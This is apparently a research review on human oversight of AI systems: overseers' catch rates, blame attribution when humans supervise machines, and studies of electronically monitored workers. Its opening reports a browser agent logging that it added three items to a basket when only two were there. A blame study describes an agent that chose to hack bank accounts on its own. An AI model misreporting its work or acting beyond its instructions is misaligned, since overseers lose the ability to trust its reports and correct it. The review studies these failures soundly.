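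An agent's account of its own work may be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Participants using the agent got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to compare the prices of aquarium tickets. In the failed pizza order, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser contained only two.

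The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a further study, twelve participants found errors faster with this display, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process, so a clear account of the process may reassure people without helping them check the result.

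An error is also much easier to notice when something visibly fails. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the automatic checks, and sometimes contained a silent defect that the checks did not detect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 27.8 per cent of the silent defects in the first round. This rose to 51.4 per cent in the second, perhaps because of practice or growing suspicion. Many were highly confident even when they missed a defect. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

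Rare errors are even harder to catch. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer has to pick out signs of trouble from everything that looks slightly odd. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 10 of them wrong, and a reviewer becomes suspicious of 8 of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the correct ones. The reviewer then has 107 outputs to investigate, 99 of them correct. At ten minutes per output, the reviewer would spend almost 18 hours to find eight errors. A busy reviewer will investigate only the most suspicious outputs and will catch fewer errors. If half the outputs were wrong, as in the flawed half of the doctors' trial, 400 of the same reviewer's 450 suspicions would be correct, which would give the reviewer good reason to keep investigating.

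Automation complacency is the drop in people's attention when a machine they monitor is usually right. One of twelve people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described checking an AI's work carefully at first, but added, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Checking less is a sensible way to save effort as long as the system stays as reliable as it has been. Short experiments with frequent errors probably underestimate complacency because they give it little time to develop.

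Time pressure makes the problem worse, according to the same interviews. One person admitted to accepting lower-quality work when rushing. Productivity targets can have this effect on a whole workforce if they reward people for accepting outputs quickly. But extra time may not be enough on its own. The doctors in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes per case, and flawed suggestions still misled them.

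The way a system asks for a decision may also affect whether people catch its errors. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) describes RisCanvi, a program used in Catalan prisons to predict whether an inmate will reoffend. Officials see the program's assessment before they record any judgment of their own, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. They agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of its positive predictions prove correct. The study suggests that the program's assessment anchors the official's. But the high agreement could also arise because the program is right about most of the inmates it rates as low-risk.

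An overseer who reads the evidence correctly may still fail to act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which 20 trainee radiologists assessed breast images and recommended what to do next. Some saw an incorrect AI estimate of the patient's risk. In 19.4 per cent of the cases where trainees categorised the image correctly despite an incorrect estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the estimate. An employer that tested only whether these trainees could read an image would have missed this failure.

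The trainees could ignore the AI. Many overseers have less control, like the driver in Chiodo and colleagues' example, who could only accept or refuse a route. Stopping a dangerous machine can save lives, but stopping a system that schedules ambulances may also cause harm. Laboratory experiments reveal little about this problem, because participants can usually change an answer without harming anyone.

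### Where human review has worked

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from cancer screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two readers, which is the standard procedure, or with AI support. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so AI support did not increase the rate of false alarms.

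Sánchez also reports a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients. Software that marked possible growths during the procedure raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. In both trials the AI pointed to something the doctor could then examine directly. A plausible explanation in open-ended diagnosis is much harder to check. In a randomised trial of that task, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

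The screening trials are excellent evidence for giving doctors AI but weaker evidence that doctors catch the AI's errors, because they compared doctors using AI with doctors working without it, not with the AI working alone. Long-term use may also weaken the skills an overseer needs. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after they started using AI routinely, though other changes over the same period could explain part of the fall.

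*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In this study, a radiologist gave the second opinion on a mammogram after a first reading by either an AI or another person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made the mistake, so these radiologists were evidently willing to overrule a machine. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8 per cent, compared with 85.0 per cent) because it raised too many false alarms at the chosen threshold. The study suggests adjusting that threshold as one remedy, so that fewer errors reach the second reader.

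Overseers can also contribute knowledge that an AI lacks or does not use. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) examined three experiments in which a scientist worked with a team of AI agents. The scientist detected 12 per cent of the errors made by one group of agents in two of the experiments, and 26 per cent in the third. But the agents tended to find problems by reading code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense. An overseer who catches few errors can still be valuable if some of those errors would otherwise have been missed.

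Feedback is the most promising improvement for ordinary reviewers, although the evidence is tentative. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. Only 10 had told participants, in at least some conditions, whether each answer was right. When participants received both this feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, the person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.30, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.48). When they received explanations without feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31).

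None of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between them may explain the result. But feedback is a plausible explanation, since people cannot learn when to distrust a system if nobody tells them when it was wrong. Many workplaces also lack this feedback. For example, a reviewer of job applications never finds out how well the rejected candidates would have performed. Planting errors would help, because an employer can tell reviewers immediately which ones they missed.

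### What participants in an experiment do not risk

Sele and Chugunova's participants could lose only a bonus of up to 15 Swiss francs, and the doctors in Pakistan were diagnosing fictitious patients, so these experiments cannot show whether the threat of blame leads people to catch more errors. It might lead them to catch fewer, because people who feared blame might follow the AI more closely if they thought it would be harder to defend a mistake made by overruling the system than one made by agreeing with it.

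A low catch rate is also weak evidence of why a company employs an overseer. Sele and Chugunova asked their participants how often a human should remain involved when algorithms make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average answer was 75, even though human adjustments had made the predictions in the experiment less accurate. Managers could sincerely believe in human review too. There would be stronger evidence that an overseer was there to take the blame if a company had measured its reviewers' catch rate, found it was low, and kept citing their approval in its defence without giving them more time or better information.

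## Experiments on whom people blame when a human was watching

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked 786 people in the United States to judge fatal crashes in cars with two drivers. One drove, and the other had to step in if the first made a mistake. Either could be a human or a machine. In one version, the main driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian, the second driver did nothing, and the pedestrian died. Participants rated on 100-point scales how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

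When a human and a machine shared the driving and both made a mistake, people blamed the human more. When the machine drove and the human supervised, as with Tesla's Autopilot, the human's average blame rating was 73 and the machine's was 57. When the human drove and the machine supervised, the ratings were 78 for the human and 53 for the machine. A second study, with 779 people, found the same pattern. Participants considered humans and machines equally competent, so they did not blame the machine less because they thought it was a worse driver.

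Elish describes the operator as absorbing blame for a technology's failure, but these ratings suggest that a human supervisor reduces the machine's blame without taking on more. A human supervising another human scored 74, about the same as a human supervising a machine. The machine's rating fell from 68 when a second machine supervised it to 57 when a human did. Under comparative fault, however, a smaller share for one party means a larger share for another. If a court divided fault in proportion to these ratings, the supervisor's share would rise from half to 56 per cent. In the Benavides case, which concerned a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on the driver.

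People blamed humans and machines almost equally when only one driver made a mistake. If the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into a pedestrian, the second driver scored 84 if it was a machine and 87 if it was a human. A human main driver scored only 19 when the machine swerved, so people put little blame on a human merely for being there. But someone who oversees an AI system usually faces the first kind of case, in which both err, because a harmful error that gets through is both the system's mistake and the overseer's failure to stop it. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be lenient with carmakers in such cases, which would weaken the pressure to improve the cars.

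### Doctors who follow or overrule an AI

An overseer who fears blame may be safer agreeing with the AI. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in all four versions. Participants then rated whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, on a scale from 1 to 7. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

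Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Their German participants included 248 hospital physicians, the profession that supplies those experts.

| Average rating of the physician's decision (1–7) | Tobia and colleagues, US adults | Tacconelli and colleagues, US adults | Tacconelli and colleagues, German physicians |
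|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

In the first experiment, physicians were judged much more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it, a gap of 1.14 standard deviations. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, they were judged slightly more harshly for rejecting it (0.31), even though that meant giving the usual treatment. The repeat also found a penalty for rejecting standard advice, but among American adults the gap had shrunk from 1.9 points to 0.7. It found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice. Hindsight may explain some of the penalty, because the AI looks right when a patient is harmed after the physician rejects its advice.

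Radiologists face a similar penalty. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave 282 mock jurors the case of a patient with a bleed in the brain (*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 2026). An AI system correctly marked the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 per cent of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent when the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing it.

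An earlier experiment by the same team used the same case. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable for agreeing with the AI than for disagreeing with it. Telling jurors how often the AI made errors also made them less likely to find the radiologist liable. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, described the pressure on radiologists to agree with the AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird expects this pressure to lead to unnecessary scans and tests, because a radiologist who doubts an AI's false alarm has a reason to go along with it.

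The second reading reduced blame for the same injury. It might also prevent injuries, since a radiologist who forms an opinion first is less likely to anchor on the AI's answer, but the experiment could not test that. A hospital would have to count missed bleeds before and after introducing double reading to learn whether it protected patients as well as staff.

### Handing over a decision to avoid punishment

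People sometimes hand over a decision so that someone else will take the blame for it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured this in a laboratory game without AI. Each group of four had a decision-maker, a deputy and two recipients. The decision-maker could split 20 points equally (5 each), split them unfairly (9 each for the decision-maker and deputy, 1 each for the recipients), or pass the choice to the deputy, who could not refuse it. Afterwards, one recipient could spend a point to take away up to seven points from the other players. Players were paid 3 Swiss francs per point.

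Decision-makers who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When the deputy chose it instead, the deputy lost 3.96 and the decision-maker only 1.31. Decision-makers seem to have anticipated this, since 56 per cent delegated the choice when recipients could punish, compared with only 17 per cent when they could not. Those who delegated also earned the most, an average of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When punishment was possible, unfair splits were about as common in groups that could delegate (39 per cent) as in groups that could not (38 per cent).

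In another version, the decision-maker could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40 per cent chance of picking the unfair split. If it did, the decision-maker lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing that split directly. Delegating to the die therefore reduced punishment, but by much less than delegating to a person. By analogy, a company might escape some blame by automating a decision, and more by putting a person in charge of the automation.

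The analogy is weak in one respect because the deputy chose freely and shared the profit, so punishing the deputy was reasonable. An overseer who has little chance of noticing an error and gains nothing from it deserves less blame, but the game does not test whether people would recognise that.

### What fewer options do to an overseer's sense of responsibility

Participants in all these experiments judged other people, but Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked overseers to judge themselves. In their simulation, 274 people supervised a delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to select one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, so different groups had six, four, two or one to choose from.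 In the first nine emergencies, the correct action remained available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so everyone had at least one crash to answer questions about.

People with only one available action made better and faster decisions than the other groups. Cutting the options from six to four or two brought no detectable improvement. The group with one action also felt much less responsible for the crash and were less inclined to think they had caused it or could have foreseen it. People with two or four actions felt about as responsible as people with six. The groups did not differ detectably in how responsible they held the AI's developer, and differed only slightly in how responsible they held the AI itself.

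Leaving only one action on the screen reduced crashes, but it also left overseers feeling least responsible. A company that wanted someone to accept responsibility would therefore leave at least two, even though these results suggest that this would not improve safety. Overseers with one action could still reject it, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions, and rejecting it would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require human oversight at all when the person contributes so little.

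They also warn that designers may be tempted to add "pseudo-choices", options that make no difference to the outcome. The tenth emergency suggests this could work, because people with several actions to choose from felt more responsible for the crash than people with one, even though nobody could have prevented it. The people with several actions had also made more mistakes earlier, which may have influenced their answers. But if the appearance of choice is enough, a company could add a useless second button to make its overseer more willing to take the blame.

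Losing a sense of responsibility did not make this group less safe, because the AI's restrictions were always right until the last emergency. Real software will sometimes grey out the correct action. Safety then depends on someone objecting, and people who feel little responsibility for the outcome may not do so. A company could have both safety and responsibility if it restricted the overseer and held whoever sets the restrictions responsible for them.

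### When people blame the overseer less

Other experiments suggest that people mainly blame whoever chose the harmful act, even when they could blame a human instead. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five studies in Britain and the United States about an AI agent that hacks into bank accounts. When a user had asked the agent only to make money and it chose to hack on its own, 50 participants rated the agent's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. In a second study, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking rated the user's blame at 87 and the agent's at 47.

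People still judged humans more harshly for the same choice. A person who hacked accounts when an AI's only instruction was to make money scored 94, while an AI that did so after a person's request scored 74. In another study, a user left an agent unsupervised, and the agent's developer had skipped safety tests that could have revealed the problem. Participants held this user less responsible than other participants held the user in a version without a developer, even though leaving the agent alone was a failure of oversight. Ratings of the agent barely changed. When a company has also visibly failed, people may therefore blame the overseer less.

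Overseers also seem to receive less blame as their role shrinks. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, asked 300 adults about a reviewer who had confirmed an inappropriate legal recommendation. The reviewer's responsibility averaged 5.56 out of 7 when the AI had only searched and organised documents, and 4.44 when the AI had drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could revise. It fell to 3.87 when the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors, below the AI's rating of 4.76. A moral crumple zone would have produced the opposite result. The evidence is fairly weak because the three scenarios differed in several ways at once and the recruitment records were incomplete. Participants also rated only the reviewer and the AI, not the reviewer's employer.

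An AI is not a legal person, so a court cannot assign it any fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where jurors put that fault instead. Each of 199 mock jurors judged two of four cases, one of which involved an AI deleting a business's data. Jurors divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI, then divided it again after learning that the AI could not bear any. In the first round, about 36 per cent of jurors blamed the AI in at least one case.

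In a case about a leaked manuscript, three of these jurors initially assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One then moved the AI's share to the company. Another divided it among the other three in proportion to their existing shares, giving the victim 12 per cent, the company 47 and the user 41. The third gave the victim 25, the company 30 and the user 45, which reduced the company's share.

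In 73 per cent of the 97 judgments where jurors had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on some of the AI's share. This counts as a shift in blame only if the company should answer for everything its AI does. The victim or user took on more than they would have if the AI's share had been divided in proportion to everyone's existing blame in only 27 per cent. In a similar number, 26 of the 97, the company took on all or nearly all of the AI's share. Jurors disagreed widely about who should take the blame, but they did not consistently shift it to the user.

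In these experiments, people seem to judge a human more harshly than a machine for the same mistake, especially when the human visibly failed to step in. They are more lenient when they can see that the person had little control or that a company was careless, so the experiments do not support a general tendency to blame the nearest human. What people can see may depend on whether the oversight record covers the company's choices as well as the overseer's.

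### From mock jurors to real disputes

Participants in these experiments read a few paragraphs stating what happened and answered individually. Real jurors hear the parties dispute what happened, listen to opposing experts, and deliberate together. They also hear only the evidence that the judge admits, which usually excludes whether a defendant can afford to pay. The differences between versions of a case are therefore more informative than the percentages, which are not a reason to expect three-quarters of real juries to find against a radiologist who overrules a correct AI.

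Even a shift of a few percentage points in fault can decide a claim, because in some American states a victim who bears half the fault recovers nothing. Judgments also depend on who makes them. Across all versions of the cancer case, German physicians rated the treating physician's decision 0.67 points higher than American adults did, which suggests that a court guided by medical experts may be more forgiving than a jury.

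Penn State notes that malpractice claims usually end in settlements outside the public record, which is one reason researchers use invented cases. Tobia and colleagues argue that their results are also relevant to settlements, because each side negotiates with a likely verdict in mind. Employers can also discipline an overseer without a trial. A manager who reads a short incident report and decides whom to reprimand is in much the same position as the participants in these experiments, except that the manager may have set the overseer's workload.

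## What studies of electronically monitored workers found

Recording what overseers do might make them more careful, even if nobody reads the record. If electronic performance monitoring (EPM) improves work in general, monitored overseers might catch more of an AI system's errors. Researchers have studied monitored workers since the 1980s, mostly in laboratories and call centres.

According to Tomczak, Lanzo and Aguinis, electronic performance monitoring (EPM) includes surveillance cameras, software that tracks or blocks computer and phone use, fitness trackers and GPS.

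### Laboratory tasks, surveys and field experiments

In a typical laboratory study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. The experimenter decides at random who is monitored, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the monitoring. But unlike in a job, nobody's salary or career depends on how well they do the task.

Surveys reach people with real jobs but are worse at showing causes. Jeske and Santuzzi (2015), in *Monitoring what and how*, surveyed 190 student workers and found that close monitoring, such as cameras and phone recording, was associated with lower job satisfaction and less commitment to the employer. The monitoring may have caused this, but simple, repetitive jobs are the easiest to monitor, and people may dislike those jobs anyway.

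*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) reviewed 63 studies and identified only three field experiments, which combine real work with random assignment. In one, monitored airline captains saved fuel, especially when they had a specific limit to meet.

### More stress, and little sign of better work

Siegel and colleagues combined the 63 studies they collected, which covered 70 separate samples of people, in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies' results). Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, did the same with 73 samples and 17,512 people. Both report correlations between monitoring and an outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The brackets in the table contain 95 per cent confidence intervals,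 which show how uncertain each average is.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 version | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance overall | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Performance of core tasks | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) | no separate figure |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
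| Rule-breaking and similar behaviour | no figure | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

These correlations are small. Suppose an employer monitors half its workers, and half of all the workers are highly stressed. A correlation of 0.11 would then mean that 55.5 per cent of the monitored workers were highly stressed, compared with 44.5 per cent of the others. Siegel and colleagues argue that even a small effect matters when monitoring continues for hours a day over many years.

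The 2020 version of Ravid's analysis found that monitored workers performed slightly better on core tasks. Ravid and colleagues later expanded the analysis to 94 samples and 23,461 people and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Both versions found that monitoring increases stress.

The average effect can be near zero even if monitoring helps in some workplaces and does damage in others. In the 2020 version, the estimated correlation between monitoring and core task performance ranged from −0.12 to 0.26 across the middle 80 per cent of settings. The airline captains show that monitoring can work when people know what to improve, can improve it on every flight, and can see from a number whether they have succeeded.

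For overseers, accuracy matters more than quantity, so the results for quality are especially relevant. Siegel and colleagues found 15 samples in which researchers measured work quality. Its average correlation with monitoring was −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.10), the same as for quantity.

Siegel and colleagues looked up the correlation between stress and performance in a large database of research articles and found that it was only 0.01, which suggests that a more stressed overseer may not miss more errors. Stress is still bad for workers, even if it doesn't affect their performance.

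### Why some reviews were more positive

Carroll (2006) concluded from an earlier meta-analysis that more monitoring went with better performance. Carroll treated monitoring as a way of giving people feedback, which often improves performance by itself. According to CEBMa, an organisation that promotes evidence-based management, a meta-analysis by Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback raised performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations across 131 controlled studies, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2, although the effect varied considerably. If a review includes only monitoring with feedback, the gains it attributes to monitoring may therefore come from the feedback.

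Like Carroll, Backhaus found a positive relationship between monitoring and performance in a 2019 meta-analysis. Siegel and colleagues cited that meta-analysis when they predicted the same result, and they registered their prediction before starting. Their failure to confirm it is more convincing than if they had set out to show that monitoring doesn't work.

The reviews also drew on different studies. Ravid and colleagues finished their search in December 2019, while Siegel and colleagues updated theirs in April 2022. Siegel and colleagues left out studies of devices that track whether hospital staff clean their hands, reasoning that hand hygiene is a single, well-defined behaviour and most work has many parts. This makes sense for a general review of work, but it removed some of the studies closest to safety. An overseer's most important duty can also be a single, well-defined behaviour,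 such as pressing a stop button.

The definition of performance also matters. Siegel and colleagues mostly used experimental measures, such as speed or the number of correct entries, and ratings of call-centre staff. Ravid and colleagues combined core tasks with learning and "contextual performance", which *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance* describes as behaviour that helps the organisation but goes beyond formal duties. Combining them lowered the 2020 correlation from 0.11 to 0.05. Ravid and colleagues also corrected their results for unreliable measurement, but this made little difference, as the uncorrected figure for core tasks was 0.10.

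### Whether the purpose of monitoring matters

A company can use the same recording to coach a reviewer or to discipline one. Ravid and colleagues compared studies by what workers had been told the monitoring was for, using categories from their earlier review, *EPM 20/20*. The table shows their 2020 results.

| Stated purpose | Core tasks | Stress | Attitudes to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging performance or preventing losses | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.17) | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.22) | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.03) |
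| Safety or administration | 0.20 (0.03 to 0.36) | 0.16 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.10) |
| Development and training | too few studies | no studies | 0.20 (−0.26 to 0.61) |
| None | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.07) | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.30) | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.05) |

Monitoring for safety or administration had the largest correlation with performance. This category includes both monitoring that protects people from harm and monitoring that documents behaviour for legal purposes. It would cover a camera that helps police officers stay out of danger and a log that a company keeps for its lawyers. The result may support protective oversight, but it cannot show which of the two kinds of monitoring improves work.

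Siegel and colleagues did not find the same pattern. The correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.04 (−0.12 to 0.05) when the purpose of monitoring was to maintain performance and 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10) when workers had no explanation. They considered the differences too small and uncertain to interpret. Studies of monitoring for different purposes also differ in their tasks and participants, so even a clear difference between these groups of studies might have had another cause.

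There is almost no evidence on monitoring used to develop workers. Ravid and colleagues report that people find monitoring stressful whatever its characteristics, but none of the studies of developmental monitoring had measured stress. Siegel and colleagues found two laboratory samples that had measured its effect on performance. The average correlation was 0.00, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.17, which is wide enough to include a useful benefit or similar harm. Studies of in-vehicle video with coaching for drivers test developmental monitoring more directly.

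Feedback does not clearly make monitoring easier for workers to tolerate, either. In the studies that Siegel and colleagues reviewed, monitoring correlated with stress at 0.27 (0.21 to 0.33) when it included feedback and at −0.02 (−0.15 to 0.11) when it did not. Job satisfaction was also lower with feedback. The correlation with performance was slightly higher with feedback (0.05) than without it (−0.02), but both intervals included zero.

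The difference in stress may have little to do with feedback. All 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from real workplaces. Across laboratory studies as a whole, monitoring had no correlation with stress, but in the field the correlation was 0.16. People in the feedback studies may have been more stressed because they had a job to lose. Feedback can also be of little use to the person receiving it. A message such as "you have completed 140 cases" adds pressure without helping a reviewer find mistakes. The reviewer could learn something from a message that case 87 contained a false diagnosis.

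Ravid and colleagues found clearer results for how an employer monitors people. Workers had better attitudes when the employer told them more about the monitoring (0.24, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.39) and when they had more control over its methods and timing (0.24, from 0.12 to 0.36). They had worse attitudes when the monitoring was more invasive, meaning that it collected more kinds of data, singled out individuals or gave them less control (−0.17, from −0.25 to −0.08). They also performed worse under more invasive monitoring (−0.22, from −0.42 to −0.01), though only six samples tested this. It was unclear whether workers performed better when they were told more about the monitoring (0.10, from −0.06 to 0.25).

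Ravid and colleagues consider tracking a person's body or location more invasive than tracking their work. Yet compared with no monitoring, tracking the person had a correlation of 0.19 (0.03 to 0.34) with core task performance, while tracking the work had almost none. This complicates the case against invasive monitoring. Tracking the person may be more effective, or researchers may just have studied it in jobs where monitoring was more useful.

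### What reviewers recommend

Advice to employers often goes further than these measurements support. DMEC's *Weighing In on Electronic Performance Monitoring* suggests using the results mainly for coaching and feedback rather than solely for punishment. It also suggests monitoring teams instead of individuals, telling people in advance when monitoring will happen, and monitoring workers less often if they meet the standard. Ravid and colleagues advise employers to state a clear purpose, be open about the monitoring and make it no more invasive than necessary.

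The advice about openness and invasiveness is reasonably well supported as a way to avoid resentment. The advice about coaching is plausible, and Siegel's doctoral dissertation concludes that the purpose of monitoring affects how employees perceive it. But workers can prefer coaching to punishment without doing better work because of it, and the meta-analyses contain too few studies to show whether coaching improves their work.

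Some of the advice could also backfire when applied to overseers. If the standard is 100 approvals a day, a reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading will meet it and then be monitored less than a careful colleague. Monitoring teams rather than individuals may suit overseers better. A hospital could learn from its radiologists' combined results that they were missing an AI tool's errors, without building a file on any one radiologist.

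### Monitored workers who felt less responsible

Monitoring can also change whom people hold responsible for their own conduct. The management researcher Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 employees and found that monitored employees were more likely to break rules. Because workers who already break rules may attract more monitoring, the team also ran an experiment with 200 employees in the United States. Fortune (2022) reports that those told they were under electronic surveillance were more likely to cheat on a series of tasks.

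Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a weaker sense of responsibility. In an account republished by EQ Consultants, they write that monitored participants were more likely than unmonitored ones to say that the authority figure in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour, and less likely to take responsibility themselves. Thiel told BRINK that the effect was weaker in organisations that generally treated their employees fairly.

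Monitoring could make both overseers and the people who monitor them less careful. A worker who knows that a security team receives every approval in real time may assume that the team will stop anything dangerous, while the team may assume that the worker has read each request. Thiel and colleagues did not test this, and cheating on a task differs from missing an error. But Faas and colleagues' drone experiment also showed that a tool can lower an overseer's sense of responsibility, in that case by leaving only one action to choose from.

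*Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a field experiment in which a telemarketing company told employees about fewer bad calls than it had found, so that monitoring seemed weaker than it was. Cheating increased, as one would expect if people behave better when they think they might be caught, but a substantial number of employees did not cheat more.

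These results need not conflict. The telemarketers knew exactly what the company was checking and could work out their chances of being caught, while Thiel studied monitoring in general. Monitoring may deter the specific cheating it can detect while making people feel less responsible for everything else. In Siegel and colleagues' review, which included Thiel's work, monitoring was associated with slightly more rule-breaking on average. Most of that evidence came from reports by employees or their colleagues rather than from experiments that randomly assigned monitoring.

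*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes an experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins, a job in which mistakes are easy to count. Monitoring improved the quality of the students' work only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh. It also made them substantially less punctual, whatever the penalties. The researchers did not monitor punctuality, and they think the students were retaliating for being distrusted. About 10 per cent of the students stole coins, with or without monitoring.

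The penalties raised accuracy in a task that resembles checking, which is some of the best evidence in this report that blame can prevent errors. But the students had what they needed to identify the coins. Harsher penalties would have done less to help the doctors in Pakistan who were misled by ChatGPT's flawed suggestions.

### When software does the monitoring

Employers increasingly use software to assign, track and evaluate work, a practice known as algorithmic management. *AI and jobs* (2025) summarises research that links this practice to more surveillance, more intense work, less autonomy and lower job satisfaction. It also describes a 2024 experiment on an online platform for short paid tasks, in which people worked under either an AI or a human manager. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, motivation or how fairly they felt treated. Because everyone had a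 manager, the experiment provides little evidence about whether monitoring helps, and none that people work more carefully for an AI.

Other experiments disagree about how people respond to AI managers. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) suggests that this is partly because many of them are unrealistic. They often ask people to imagine a situation, which does not recreate the pressure of being watched in real time, or use a single task, which leaves no time for repeated evaluations to change how people work. The paper's own study found that workers tolerated lower pay under AI management without losing motivation. Motivated overseers can still miss errors, so this result is of limited use in predicting the share of errors they catch.

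*When Algorithms Manage Humans* (2025), a study of gig workers, draws a more useful distinction between the intensity of algorithmic control (how much the software monitors and restricts people) and its clarity (whether people can understand, predict and challenge its decisions). Most existing questionnaires mainly measure intensity, so they would give the same score to two companies that recorded every click, even if one let reviewers see their records and correct mistakes, and the other showed them the records only at a disciplinary hearing.

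### From monitored workers to overseers

The workers in these studies mostly produced something all day, such as calls, data entries or paper aeroplanes, while an overseer may spend most of the day looking at correct outputs and waiting for a wrong one. Monitoring can more easily make someone type faster than notice a rare error. Siegel and colleagues also point out that researchers have rarely studied jobs in which other people depend on the worker, such as healthcare, where monitoring may have different effects.

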